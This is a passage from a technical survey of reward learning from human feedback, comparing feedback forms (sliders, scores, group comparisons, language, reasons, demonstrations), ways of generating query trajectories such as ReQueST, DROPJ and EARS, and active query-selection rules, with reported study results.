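A slider lets the person say how strongly they prefer one clip. In the response model of Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, the slider runs from −1 to 1 and its position is

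(R₁ − R₂) / g, cut off at −1 and 1, plus a random error

where g is the lead at which this particular person pushes the slider all the way. In the earlier example of the wheeled robot, segment 1's lead was 2w₁ + w₂. Picking segment 2 shows only that this lead is negative, which leaves half of the possible weights. A slider set halfway towards segment 2 says that the lead equals −g/2, which pins the weights to a line if g is known. It isn't known, since some people use the ends of a slider freely and others stay near the middle, so the software estimates g along with the weights.

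Wilde and colleagues prove that, for the same questions and without noise, the worst-case error with a slider is never larger than with plain choices. This follows almost directly from the geometry, so the experiments are more useful evidence. The slider also led to better learning in a driving simulation and in two user studies with a real robot arm serving drinks (18 and 14 participants, according to Bıyık's thesis). Their reward was a weighted sum of hand-chosen features, and an exact equation is especially valuable for a reward of that form.

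With scores, a person rates a single clip instead of comparing two. The standard response model is score = partial return + random error, and the software fits it by least squares. Christiano's team avoided scores because they found it much easier for people to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently, especially on the robot tasks and new behaviours such as the backflip. The team's test with a synthetic teacher showed that even error-free scores can be hard to learn from on the robot tasks.

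Scores have done better in later work with people. Eight participants rated trajectories for *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) and often gave different ratings to trajectories with similar true returns. Even so, agents trained on their ratings did only slightly worse than agents trained on simulated ratings. The scale can also be coarser. Bıyık describes adding labels such as "bad", "neutral" and "good" to ordinary comparisons, and *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes good-or-bad ratings as fast and easy to give but requiring more queries.

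### Comparing groups

A designer can make the difference between behaviours easier to see instead of asking for a finer answer. *Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023) does this with a simulated robot that searches a house for an object. The robot's reward is a weighted sum of five aims, including speed, exploration and safety. People saw two groups of trajectories, each produced with its own set of weights, and said which group they preferred. One hurried search might be luck, but two in the same group suggest that the policy tends to hurry. The response model treats each answer as a hard constraint that rules out any weights inconsistent with it.

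The researchers then asked people whether the resulting behaviour suited the situation, such as a search at midnight near a sleeping child. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Question | Answers | Trajectories watched | Match with experts' weights | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 50 | 100 | 0.36 | 0.552 |
| Groups of two | 25 | 100 | 0.94 | 0.650 |
| Groups of five | 10 | 100 | 0.86 | 0.588 |

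Hwang and colleagues report a relative gain of 17.8% for groups over pairs, from 0.552 to 0.650, which is just under ten percentage points. Part of that gap may come from the fitting, because the team fitted the pairs with a Bradley-Terry model and the groups with constraints. Using groups halved the number of answers but didn't reduce how much people had to watch. It took 500 pairs to bring the match with the experts' weights up to 0.90.

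### Treating every form as a choice

A sentence or a shove isn't a clip and has no return, so the formulas above don't apply to it directly. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a general way around this. First, list the options the person could have chosen from, even if nobody showed them a list. Second, translate each option into the robot behaviour it stands for, a step they call grounding. Then assume that the person chooses noisily in favour of higher return:

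P(option c) = exp(β R(c)) / sum of exp(β R(c′)) over all the options c′

Here R(c) is the return of the behaviour that c stands for, or its average if c stands for several.

Someone who switches a robot off as it rolls towards a vase has chosen between pressing the button and doing nothing. Pressing the button represents the trajectory so far followed by the robot staying still, and doing nothing represents the trajectory the robot was about to complete. The formula then reduces to a Bradley-Terry comparison of those two trajectories, although the person never saw a query. For a demonstration, the options are all the trajectories the person might have shown, and for a physical correction, they are all the ways the person might have pushed the robot's arm.

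Because every form yields a probability for the same reward function, software can multiply the probabilities and learn from a demonstration, three comparisons and a push on the robot together. It can also ask for whichever form is expected to give the most information for the effort involved. In Jeon and colleagues' simulations, demonstrations were the best choice early on and comparisons were better later. The person's choice of form is also informative, since someone who switches the robot off could have nudged it instead.

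The approach has several gaps:

- The designer has to guess the options. A person steering an arm with a keyboard can't produce most of the trajectories the arm could follow, so a clumsy demonstration may look like a preference for clumsiness.
- The grounding can be wrong. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish a robot relative to what they expected of it, so a "good" early in training may describe worse behaviour than a "bad" later on. Their fix is to ground a punishment in the trajectory the person expected, which nobody observes.
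- Some answers don't stand for any behaviour. It is hard to say which trajectory "7 out of 10" refers to.
- The formula for combining answers assumes that, given the reward function, each answer is independent of the others. A tired or irritated person may violate this.

Jeon and colleagues accept that their formalism won't fit every form of feedback, and warn that a wrong model of the person giving it could produce a worse reward than one written by hand.

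### Saying it in words

An instruction such as "avoid the rug" fits this scheme. The options are the phrases the person might have used, and each phrase stands for all the trajectories consistent with it. With N possible phrases, an instruction can convey at most log₂ N bits. Considering the other phrases also prevents overly literal readings. A robot that never moves obeys "do not go into the water", but someone who wanted that behaviour would have told it to stay still.

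Comparative language feedback is closer to an ordinary query. The person watches one clip and says how the next should differ, for example "further from the stove". In Jeon and colleagues' terms, this is a comparison between the clip and changed versions of it. The feedback identifies which feature to change, which a click on the better of two clips does not. But the software must first learn which motions count as "further from the stove", and any errors in what it learns carry over into the reward.

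Shankar and colleagues tested open-ended spoken comments against two alternatives with the ten participants mentioned earlier. A questionnaire about the robot's speed, distance and notifications took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average, and commenting took 6 minutes 16 seconds. Comparing every pair of settings would have taken 153 queries, and nobody came close to finishing in the 30 minutes allowed. Participants rated commenting as less of a burden than comparing on every measure. They rated it as less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire, but average effort and frustration were slightly higher, which the researchers attributed to one participant who had just finished the comparisons.

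This is good evidence that exhaustive comparison is a bad idea for people who tire easily. It is weaker evidence against comparisons in general, because software that chooses its questions would not ask all 153. The study also measured burden rather than how well each method captured what people wanted. In addition, a language model turned the comments into decision trees that control the robot, without a reward function.

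Hwang and colleagues also had ChatGPT turn a single verbal instruction into reward weights. People gave the resulting behaviour 0.600 on the measure in the table above, a better result than from comparing 50 pairs, but not better than from 25 comparisons between groups of two.

### Giving a reason

People comparing two behaviours can also give reasons for their choice. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), a person compared two drives by an off-road robot in simulation and ticked reasons for the choice, such as "safe clearance", "shorter path" or "smoothness". Offering K possible reasons raises the maximum information in an answer by K bits, though reasons that usually occur together add less.

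The response model uses Bradley-Terry to predict the choice, and a second output of the reward network uses a logistic function to give each reason its own probability of being ticked. The reasons influence the reward only through a layer that both outputs share, which has to represent things like clearance to predict the ticks.

The researchers collected 350 answers and trained the robot on its task reward plus the learned reward multiplied by 0.1 or 0.2. They also tested regularisation that penalises large rewards and sudden jumps between steps. Three annotators judged the resulting drives without knowing which method had produced them. The table gives percentages for both multiples.

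| Reward model trained on | Success (0.1) | Preferred by annotators (0.1) | Success (0.2) | Preferred by annotators (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 67 | 33 | 65 | 23 |
| Choices and reasons | 73 | 65 | 68 | 67 |
| Choices, regularised | 75 | 68 | 82 | 82 |
| Choices and reasons, regularised | 78 | 67 | 73 | 80 |

Reasons clearly helped compared with choices alone, but regularisation alone did better than reasons alone in every column and took no extra work from anybody. Adding reasons to regularisation raised success at the lower multiple, lowered it at the higher one, and made little difference to the annotators, though the combination kept the robot furthest from obstacles. On these results, reasons are hard to justify as a way to improve performance, at least until someone tests them on a task where smoothing the reward doesn't account for most of the improvement. They might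 still help to keep a reward model from relying on accidental features, or to justify safety judgements about imagined behaviour.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a study from the same month, is more favourable to explanations. Its 12 participants answered preference queries with and without explanations. The explanations had a large effect on the reward reached after ten queries and reduced the workload participants reported. However, participants did not rank any set-up significantly higher than the others.

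### Starting from a demonstration

Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations help most at the start, which fits a method Bıyık and colleagues call DemPref. The person first demonstrates the task, and the software uses Bayes' rule to turn the demonstration into an initial probability distribution over the reward weights. It then refines that distribution with comparisons. The order matters because the software can choose better questions if it already has a rough estimate of the weights, while a demonstration carries the same information whenever the person gives it.

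In simulation, one demonstration greatly reduced the number of comparisons needed. Comparisons alone took 30 queries on a driving task, 35 on a lunar lander and 20 on a robot arm to match one demonstration plus 10 comparisons. Three demonstrations were worse than one on the robot arm, where good demonstrations are hard to give.

Fifteen people then taught a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. Each trained it twice, once with five demonstrations and once with DemPref, using one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They rated the DemPref arm as better at the task and preferred the method for future use. With demonstrations alone, the arm often didn't reach for the goal, because the learned reward put too much weight on avoiding the obstacle. People struggled to give demonstrations with the keyboard controls, but they didn't find DemPref significantly easier.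 Several complained about waiting around 45 seconds for each question, and one found it hard to see the purpose of the questions. In a second study on the arm, 12 people found questions easier when the software took into account how hard each one would be to answer.

The first study shows that comparisons improve on demonstrations, but not that the demonstration was needed, because nobody trained the arm with comparisons alone. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons leave less ambiguity about the reward than demonstrations do, since they can rank any two trajectories, whereas a demonstration only shows that one trajectory is better than others from the same starting state. That result applies to the full set of possible comparisons. With only 15 comparisons, a demonstration still gives a useful head start.

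The broadest test of different forms used simulated feedback instead of people. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six forms in ten environments: scores, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of what kinds of step are good, and comparisons between such descriptions. Other forms matched or beat comparisons across the environments, and the two descriptive forms generally did best. But the simulated descriptions were averages of the true reward over clusters of similar steps, which no person could supply. Each form also had 10,000 examples to learn from, far more than the 700 answers Christiano's team used for a robot task. Collecting every form does not guarantee a better reward, since averaging the reward models from all six equalled the best single form on one running task but did no better than the average form on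 another.

### Which form to use

Few studies have compared these forms with real people on the same task, so the following advice is tentative.

- For a neural network reward and many paid annotators, use pairs with "about equal" and "can't tell" buttons, and the shortest clips that people can follow without effort.
- For a handful of hand-chosen features and one user with limited patience, try a slider.
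- If someone can show the task even roughly, start with one demonstration and then switch to comparisons.
- If policies differ in style and single runs are noisy, compare small groups.
- If people tire quickly or already know what they want, let them say it. For a few settings such as speed and distance, a questionnaire is faster still.
- Use scores when clips arrive one at a time and there is nothing to compare them with.
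- Collect reasons when somebody will read them, and try regularisation first if the only aim is a better policy.

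## Producing the behaviour to show

Most queries need behaviour to show. It can come from the agent's own runs, from recordings, from equations of motion or from a learned simulation. One recent method uses no runs and asks about made-up totals instead.

| Source | What it needs | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's runs during training | An environment where failure is cheap | Anything the agent has yet to stumble on |
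| Stored logs | Recordings from earlier use | Behaviour nobody recorded |
| Trajectories computed from known dynamics | Accurate equations for everything that moves | Effects missing from the equations |
| Runs inside a learned model | Logs that cover the relevant states | Events too unlike the logs to predict |
| Invented feature values | A good list of features, with ranges | What the behaviour would look like |

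### Filming the agent as it learns

The easiest clips to get are those the agent produces anyway during training. On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues took a quarter of their comparisons from an untrained policy and the rest from the agent's later runs. They asked less often as training went on, about half as often once the agent had twice as much experience. This left some comparisons for behaviour the agent had yet to discover. The drawback is that people can object to bad behaviour only after the agent has tried it, which is harmless in a simulator but not on a road.

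Clips from training also begin wherever the agent happened to be. Wilson and colleagues avoid this by starting both clips from the same state, but that is hard with a physical robot, because somebody has to put the robot and everything it moved back in place. Even a simulator needs a supply of sensible starting states. Christiano's team point out that when the state has many dimensions, one drawn at random is usually one the robot could never reach. For example, a random set of joint angles may put a leg through the floor.

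They therefore let the starting states differ and gave their contractors rules for handling the differences. If an Atari clip began after the player had died, contractors were to treat it as average play, but if it showed the death, they were to treat it as definitely bad.

Some ways of producing clips also rely on deterministic dynamics, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. A deterministic simulator with no reset function can still return to an earlier state by replaying the recorded actions from the beginning. If there is some randomness, such as another driver who brakes at different moments, the replay ends up in a different state. Randomness also makes clips harder to judge, even when they start from the same state. A driver who overtakes blindly and meets nobody may look better than one who waits, and many more clips are needed to show that blind overtaking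 sometimes ends badly.

### Endings that give the task away

In the standard version of several robot tasks, the simulator ends the episode when the robot falls over. Christiano and colleagues avoided such endings because they give the agent a hint about the task. The agent can learn from this hint even if the reward model has learned almost nothing. Suppose the model gives about +1 to every step. A robot that falls after 50 steps collects about 50, while one that stays up for 1,000 steps collects about 1,000. Training will therefore teach the robot to stay up, although nobody has said that falling is bad. If the model gave −1 per step instead, the robot would learn to fall as soon as possible.

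If the simulator's rule for ending an episode teaches the agent a skill, an experimenter would wrongly credit that skill to people's answers. For the robots, Christiano's team therefore replaced the ending with a penalty in the true reward, so the agent had to learn about the penalty from the answers. In the Atari games, they stopped telling the agent when it lost a life or a game, so that play became one continuous episode. They also blacked out the score in all seven games, the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro, because a reward model could have inferred the reward from these displays.

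Someone who only wants a walking robot may welcome the hint, provided it encourages the right behaviour. The hint is a problem mainly for experiments that measure how much people taught the agent. Equal lengths are also harder to arrange outside a simulator. A fallen robot can lie on the floor until time is up, but a car's run ends when it crashes.

### Working from stored logs

A company with years of recorded driving could cut its clips from those recordings and never put an untrained agent on the road. But the reward model would have to extrapolate to anything the recordings leave out. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which an agent has to cross a square map from the lower left corner to a nearby goal, with a trap towards the upper right. The demonstrations show neutral ground and then the goal. A reward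 model trained on them rewarded continuing up and to the right, past the goal and towards the trap. More demonstrations of the same kind would not have corrected this.

Missing behaviour also makes the finished agent hard to check. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, note that without a simulator, the only way to test an agent trained on logs is to run it in the real world, which risks the accidents that training on logs was meant to avoid.

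Logs used to imitate an expert need to contain good demonstrations. Logs used to train a simulator need to cover many different situations, but they don't have to show anyone doing the task well, because the simulator can combine what it learns from them into runs that nobody made. Such logs are not enough when the wanted behaviour involves unusual physics. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of helicopter aerobatics, where ordinary exploratory flights would not be enough and somebody would have to fly the actual manoeuvres.

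### Computing or learning the dynamics

If the equations of motion are known, software can compute a trajectory instead of waiting for the agent to produce one. Sadigh and colleagues did this for driving, computing trajectories that obeyed the system's dynamics in scenes with other moving agents. Their method found the right reward faster than methods that did not compute their own queries. A person can also reject a dangerous manoeuvre on screen before any car tries it. However, the software needs a model of everything that moves, including the other drivers. Such a model is realistic for a robot arm in an empty workspace, but less so for one that folds laundry.

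When nobody can write down the equations, a neural network can learn to predict what happens next. Reddy and colleagues built a method called ReQueST on such a model:

1. Record runs in the real environment without asking anyone about them. Reddy's team used random actions.
2. Train a model on the recordings that can produce plausible starting states and predict the next state after any action.
3. Use it to design four imagined trajectories. An ensemble of reward models disagrees about the first as much as possible. The second has the highest predicted reward the software can find, the third has the lowest, and the fourth is as unlike earlier queries as possible.
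4. Ask a person to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
5. Retrain the reward models and return to step 3, until the person is satisfied with what the imagined trajectories show.
6. Put an agent in the real environment. It plans by imagining the results of different actions and choosing those with the highest predicted reward.

The second kind of trajectory reveals a bad reward model early. On the map with the trap, the first such trajectory went to the upper right corner, where a "neutral" label corrected the mistake before any agent acted on it.

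ReQueST uses labels from people, but Reddy and colleagues say comparisons would work too. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a version in which people compare planned behaviours that no robot has carried out. Learning a dynamics model may take a lot of data, but the same model can then be used for several users, each with their own reward function.

Reddy's team tested ReQueST with simulated users. On the map, the agent started in the lower left during training and in the upper right, close to the trap, during testing. Reward models fitted to real training runs never learned about the trap, and 75% of the resulting test runs failed. ReQueST's reward model correctly classified every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one.

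This test was designed to suit ReQueST, and the researchers wrote the map's dynamics by hand instead of learning them. When the agent was tested from its usual starting point, ReQueST did no better than labelling real runs and sometimes did worse. Imagined trajectories are therefore most useful when the agent will face situations its training runs don't reach.

### ReQueST with real people

The random actions in step 1 can be dangerous. Rahtz and colleagues replaced them with careful exploration by people, and tested the method in a three-dimensional world that the agent saw only as images. The agent had to eat up to three apples, one of them behind a gate. In one version, the arena had no walls and the agent could fall off the edge.

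Twenty contractors explored for eight hours each, producing about 15,000 trajectories. A network learned from these to predict the next images. Contractors then watched 50-step clips generated by the network and drew a curve with the mouse to show how good each moment was. The first 500 clips came from random actions, and the next 200 were designed to have very high or very low predicted reward. Drawing the curves took 10 hours, compared with 160 hours of exploration, so most of the human effort went into collecting data for the simulator.

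A standard reinforcement learning agent, trained on the true reward, learned to eat all three apples but fell off the edge more than 900 times before learning not to. ReQueST's agent ate two on average. Its training involved between 3 and 20 times fewer falls, depending on the size of the arena, and all of them were contractors' mistakes during exploration. An agent acting at random ate one apple and fell in about half of its episodes.

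The researchers also removed every recording with a fall in it and repeated the procedure. The agent was about as safe as before, so recordings of near misses were enough. People had to see the agent approach the edge in order to mark that as bad, but they did not have to see it fall. Rahtz and colleagues point out that some dangers have no such warning zone. For example, a robot that holds a porcelain cup above a stone floor is safe until it lets go. They suggest recording drops of plastic cups and hoping that the model generalises to porcelain ones.

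Rare successes were a bigger problem than rare accidents. Only about 10 of the 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple. With simple labels instead of curves, the reward model had only those 10 examples of success, and the agent ate barely one apple per episode. The curves helped because they also rewarded getting closer to an apple. But an agent that maximised them would have walked up to an apple and stayed there, so the researchers supplemented people's answers with a hand-written bonus for eating it.

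The method also needed a lot of computation. Each simulator took about two weeks to train on eight graphics processors, and planning 15 seconds of play took about 15 minutes. The simulators were still not accurate enough to certify an agent as safe before it ran in the real environment.

### Driving inside the learned model

ReQueST also keeps people waiting. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, found that it took over three minutes to design one 50-step clip for a car-racing game. Their best ReQueST model needed 75 clips, or about four hours of computation between questions. Their own method, DROPJ (July 2026), has a person produce the behaviour instead:

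1. A network learns to simulate the game from recorded episodes. The researchers played 600 episodes themselves, mostly safely.
2. A person drives inside the learned simulator and visits unsafe states on purpose. Ten episodes took five minutes.
3. Software cuts random pairs of 20-step clips from these drives. The person says whether each clip is safe and, if both are, which is better or whether they are equal.
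4. The agent drives in the real game by planning with the learned simulator and reward model.

The safety answers are the "justifications" in the title. They change the target in the cross-entropy loss. If only one clip is safe, the target probability that it wins is 1. If both are safe, the target for the preferred clip is 0.75. A lead of about 1.1 in partial return meets the 0.75 target, since 1 / (1 + exp(−1.1)) is about 0.75. No lead is large enough to meet a target of 1, so training keeps pushing the reward of the unsafe clip down relative to the safe one. Kazantzidis and colleagues present the resulting priority for safety as a theorem. They show that safety answers have a stronger effect on an uncertain reward model, which is a reason to expect safer driving but doesn't guarantee it.

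A standard agent trained on the true reward spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass while it learned. DROPJ's agent spent none, because it did all its learning in the simulator. This count excludes the 600 recorded episodes, which deliberately included some unsafe driving. The best DROPJ model needed 500 answers, which took 66 minutes, compared with 59 minutes for the same number of plain comparisons. The 66 minutes don't include recording the episodes, which would have taken about five hours at the pace of the drives in the simulator.

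In ten test drives per method, justifications significantly reduced the share of steps on the grass compared with plain comparisons. The car slowed down for corners, which lowered its score. An agent trained on a second person's answers never touched the grass and had an average return of 2,086, against about 2,800 for the agent trained on the true reward. Having a person drive took much less time than designing clips as ReQueST does, but the evidence that it also improved the return is weak (p = 0.06).

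Other tests show how far the method depends on its inputs:

- *Recorded episodes.* With 25 episodes instead of 600, the simulator could barely reproduce a turn, yet DROPJ's agent lost little. With 10, the agent could hardly drive.
- *Wrong answers.* Changing 60% of the answers about pairs in which both cars stayed on the road did limited damage. Errors about unsafe clips were much worse, and performance collapsed once they passed 15%.
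- *Complexity.* Adding potholes and other cars to the track raised the number of recorded episodes to 800 and the number of answers to 1,500.

Two people each went through 600 queries, and both skipped the same 172, or 29%. They skipped some because the simulator had drawn something that made no sense, and others because the clips started from different situations and were hard to compare. For instance, they were instructed to skip a query when one car was returning from the grass and the other was leaving the road, because both cars were unsafe but calling them equal would have been misleading.

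### Asking about behaviour that nobody ran

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, September 2026) went further and removed the runs. Its method, EARS, begins with a conversation between two language models, one playing a stakeholder and one a facilitator. Together the models produce a short list of features and the code to measure them. For a pandemic policy, the features might be the share of people in critical condition and the strictness of the lockdown. The models also guess the lowest and highest total each feature could reach over an episode.

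An "imagined trajectory" is then a list of feature totals, each drawn at random from its range. Software generates many pairs that differ in at most two features and picks the pair on which the current candidate reward functions disagree most. A person then says which of the two is better. The answers determine the weights in a weighted sum of the features.

Software draws each feature's total separately, so many combinations are impossible. If one feature measures strictness and another counts policy changes, a draw could combine the strictest lockdown every day with dozens of changes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume that people's answers about such cases are still informative.

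The algebra supports them when the reward is a weighted sum. The wheeled robot from earlier, for example, has the reward w₁ × progress + w₂ × bumps. If someone would rather have the robot stand still than make progress of 10 with four bumps, then, unless they made a mistake, 10w₁ + 4w₂ is negative, so one bump outweighs 2.5 units of progress. This holds even if the room doesn't contain four things to bump into.

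The argument fails if the person's standards change outside the realistic range. Someone might mind each of the first few bumps a little but consider the robot wrecked after 40. Their answer to a question about 40 bumps would then reflect how much they dislike a wrecked robot, and the fitted weight would make the agent try far too hard to avoid a single bump.

The experiments covered pandemic policy, insulin dosing and motorway traffic. The researchers measured how closely the learned reward's ranking of 500 real trajectories matched the true reward's ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. On insulin dosing, with 2,000 simulated answers, EARS scored 0.74 for one true reward and 0.71 for another. Drawing values for the raw observations instead of the designed features lowered these scores to 0.44 and 0.07, because many questions then concerned quantities unrelated to the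 goal.

EARS also matched or beat two methods that learned from real trajectories. But those methods used neural networks on the raw observations, while EARS had a short list of designed features. The comparison therefore doesn't show that imagined trajectories are as informative as real ones. A fairer test would use the same features for all three methods.

It is also unclear how much we can learn about impossible behaviour from the simulated answers. The true reward is computed from real states and actions, so it can't score a list of invented totals. The researchers fitted a substitute that could, using the same 500 trajectories on which they later tested the results. This gives EARS an advantage, and the substitute doesn't reproduce any confusion that an impossible case might cause a person. In a second experiment, a language model answered the queries after reading a description of the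 goals. For one of the insulin rewards, this method scored 0.85, compared with 0.27 when a language model wrote the reward directly from the same description. For one of the traffic rewards, it did worse than direct writing. No people answered queries in either experiment, and nobody trained an agent on the learned rewards.

Reddy and colleagues had tested a related question in 2019. ReQueST chooses a trajectory that maximises

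usefulness + λ × log(probability under the learned model)

so a larger λ makes the trajectory more realistic. On the map, λ had to be 0. This let a query move the agent from its starting corner straight into the trap, which is impossible but easy to label. In a car-racing game, where each state is an image, queries that obeyed the learned dynamics worked best. Reddy and colleagues note that unrealistic images can be hard for a person to interpret. Lists of totals avoid that problem, but a doctor asked to compare two impossible patients may reasonably refuse to answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues leave open whether people can reason about such cases, and propose a study with domain experts to find out.

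## Choosing which questions to ask

A thousand clips make 499,500 possible pairs, and nobody will watch more than a small fraction of them. Many pairs would barely improve the reward model because the answer is obvious in advance. *Active* selection means scoring candidate pairs before showing them to anyone, then asking about the highest-scoring pair. Ideally, software would plan the whole series of questions, with each depending on earlier answers. That problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general, and practical methods choose each question as if it were the last.

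### Four ways to score a pair

The wheeled robot from earlier shows how the scores differ. Its three equally likely candidate pairs of weights for progress and bumps are (1, −1), (1, −3) and (1, 0). For any query, each candidate gives a probability p that the person picks segment 2, and p̄ is the average of these three probabilities.

*Random choice* ignores these probabilities and gives every pair the same chance.

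*Ensemble disagreement* uses the variance of the predictions:

score = average of (p − p̄)²

Christiano and colleagues used three neural networks instead of the three candidates. Their software drew ten times as many pairs as it needed, had each network predict the winner of each pair, and showed people the pairs on which the networks' predictions varied most.

*Volume removal* is the rule Sadigh and colleagues used for driving. After an answer, but before the rescaling step of Bayes' rule, the candidates' probabilities no longer sum to one, and the missing part is the "volume" that the answer removed. Picking segment 2 removes 1 − p̄ and picking segment 1 removes p̄. A cautious version of the rule counts on the less helpful answer:

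score = the smaller of p̄ and 1 − p̄

*Information gain* measures how many bits the answer should reveal about the weights. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), proposed it as a replacement for volume removal:

score = H(p̄) − average of H(p)

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H is the entropy of a two-way choice. It is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain.

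The table applies the last three rules to three queries. The middle query is from the earlier worked example, and the bottom one is the easy question on which the person clicked the wrong answer.

| Segment 1 | Segment 2 | p under (1, −1), (1, −3), (1, 0) | Disagreement | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any clip | The same clip | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
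| Progress 4, one bump | Progress 2, no bumps | 0.27, 0.73, 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.22 bits |
| Progress 10, five bumps | Standing still | 0.01, 0.99, 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.88 bits |

Volume removal ranks the three queries in reverse order of usefulness. The query it ranks highest shows the same clip twice, so the answer provides no information.

### Why identical clips come out on top

If the two clips are identical, all three candidates give each answer a 50% chance. Either answer therefore cuts each candidate's probability from 1/3 to 1/6, and the rule counts half the volume as removed. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 returns each to 1/3, so the answer doesn't change them.

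The rule makes sense if the person never makes mistakes. Each candidate then predicts one answer with certainty, so an average of 50% means that half of the candidates, weighted by probability, predict each answer. Either answer would rule out half of them. If the response model allows for mistakes, the average can also be 50% because every candidate gives each answer a 50% chance. Volume removal uses only the average, so it can't distinguish these cases.

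Bıyık and colleagues prove that no query scores higher than a set of identical clips, though a good query can tie with one. Their version of the rule averages over the two answers instead of taking the smaller removal. It gives 0.47 for the middle query in the table and 0.44 for the bottom one, so the order stays the same.

Volume removal still worked in earlier experiments. According to the paper, this is because the search for the best query usually stops at a local optimum, which may be a reasonable question, before it reaches the useless query of two identical clips. A tie button also helps, because identical clips then no longer get the highest possible score.

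### Why information gain favours easy questions

In the formula for information gain, H(p̄) measures how uncertain the software's prediction of the person's answer is. The average of H(p) measures the person's own uncertainty, which is how hard the answer would be to predict if the weights were known. A question scores high only if the software's prediction is uncertain and the person is sure of the answer.

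For the middle query, the software's uncertainty is 0.95 bits, but 0.74 of that is noise in the person's choice, which leaves 0.22 (the figures are rounded). For the bottom query, the uncertainty is 0.92 bits, and only 0.04 of that is noise. Someone with any of the three sets of weights would find the bottom question easy, and their answer shows whether their weights are (1, −3).

Suppose a robot fetching plates can reach for them at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second and has no information about which speed its owner prefers. With volume removal, the robot would ask the owner to compare 4.9 with 5.1. This splits the possibilities in half, but nobody could answer the question. Comparing 2 with 8 splits them at the same point, and most people could tell those speeds apart.

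A question can be easy to answer but uninformative. If all three candidates score driving freely above hitting a wall, the person will find the choice easy, but the software can already predict the answer, so the information gain is close to zero.

Disagreement has the same structure as information gain. The variance of the predictions equals p̄(1 − p̄) minus the average of p(1 − p), which is again total uncertainty minus the person's noise. Disagreement is therefore a sensible rule in theory. Its weakness in practice is more likely to be the ensemble, because three networks are a small sample of the reward functions that could explain the answers. Christiano and colleagues call their version a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate the value of the information directly.

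The estimate of information gain is accurate only if the response model is right about how reliable people are. Raising the rationality coefficient from 1 to 3 raises the middle query's score from 0.22 to 0.73 bits. Software that overestimates people's reliability will therefore ask too many close questions. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest learning a separate response model for each user.

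In their 2020 journal article, Bıyık and colleagues withdrew the 2019 paper's guarantee that choosing questions one at a time by information gain comes close to the best possible series. Its proof needs a property that information gain lacks when each question depends on earlier answers. Volume removal does have a guarantee of this kind, but only for the volume removed, and a question can remove a lot of volume without being informative, as when someone is shown identical clips.

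### Asking only what would change the decision

All these rules choose questions for learning the whole reward function, although the robot may need only part of it. Suppose the wheeled robot has to choose between a shortcut, with progress of 4 and one bump, and a detour, with progress of 2 and no bumps. The shortcut is better under (1, −1) and (1, 0), and the detour is better under (1, −3). Once an answer has ruled out (1, −3), the robot should take the shortcut whichever of the other two candidates is correct. Choosing questions by information gain would still favour one that separates those two. For example, comparing progress of 5 and ten bumps with standing still would give 0.94 bits.

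The *expected value of information* counts only improvements in the decision:

value = expected return of the best choice after the answer − expected return of the best choice now

At the start, the shortcut has an average return of 2.67 across the three candidates and the detour has 2, so the robot would take the shortcut. Suppose it first asks the question in the bottom row of the table. One time in three, the person prefers standing still, and the robot switches to the detour for a return of 2. Otherwise it takes the shortcut, whose average return is then about 3.5. The average return after asking is 3.0, so the question adds about 0.33. The later question about ten bumps adds nothing, because the robot would take the shortcut whatever the answer.

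Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, built a system on this idea for robots that ask questions while they work. They first train policies for a range of possible preferences, so the robot can estimate how good each action would be under each of them. At every step, it computes the value of asking the person to choose between two actions. It asks the best question if the value exceeds a threshold, and otherwise carries on. (The formula printed in the paper takes the best action separately for each possible preference before averaging, which would make every question worth exactly zero. The paper's description in words matches the version above.)

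The calculation makes two simplifying assumptions. The first is that the robot will ask nothing more during the run, which undervalues waiting. The second is that the robot will know the person's preference from the next step on, which overestimates how well the robot will do later. Myers and colleagues argue that these errors partly cancel out, because the future steps where the preference matters are also the ones where the robot will probably ask.

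When people compare whole trajectories, the corresponding aim is to find the single best trajectory in a fixed environment. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2023), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning and Optimization*, call this reward optimisation, as opposed to reward learning. They report that a 2020 method by Wilde and colleagues, which selects queries by regret, found the best trajectory with fewer queries than the leading method for learning the whole reward. But Wilde's method needs a planner that can quickly find the best trajectory for any candidate reward, and on many tasks this would mean training an agent several times to choose one question. Bıyık and colleagues' Gaussian process method has a variant for reward optimisation that needs no such planner. In simulation, this variant came closest to the best trajectory when there were few answers.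 The version that learns the whole reward took much longer to compute and did better, if at all, only after many queries.

The narrower aim is a disadvantage if the plan changes. A robot that never learned whether small bumps matter will have to ask more questions when somebody moves it to a room full of vases. If the designer knows about the second room in advance, the software can choose questions that cover that room too.

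### Pools, batches and waiting

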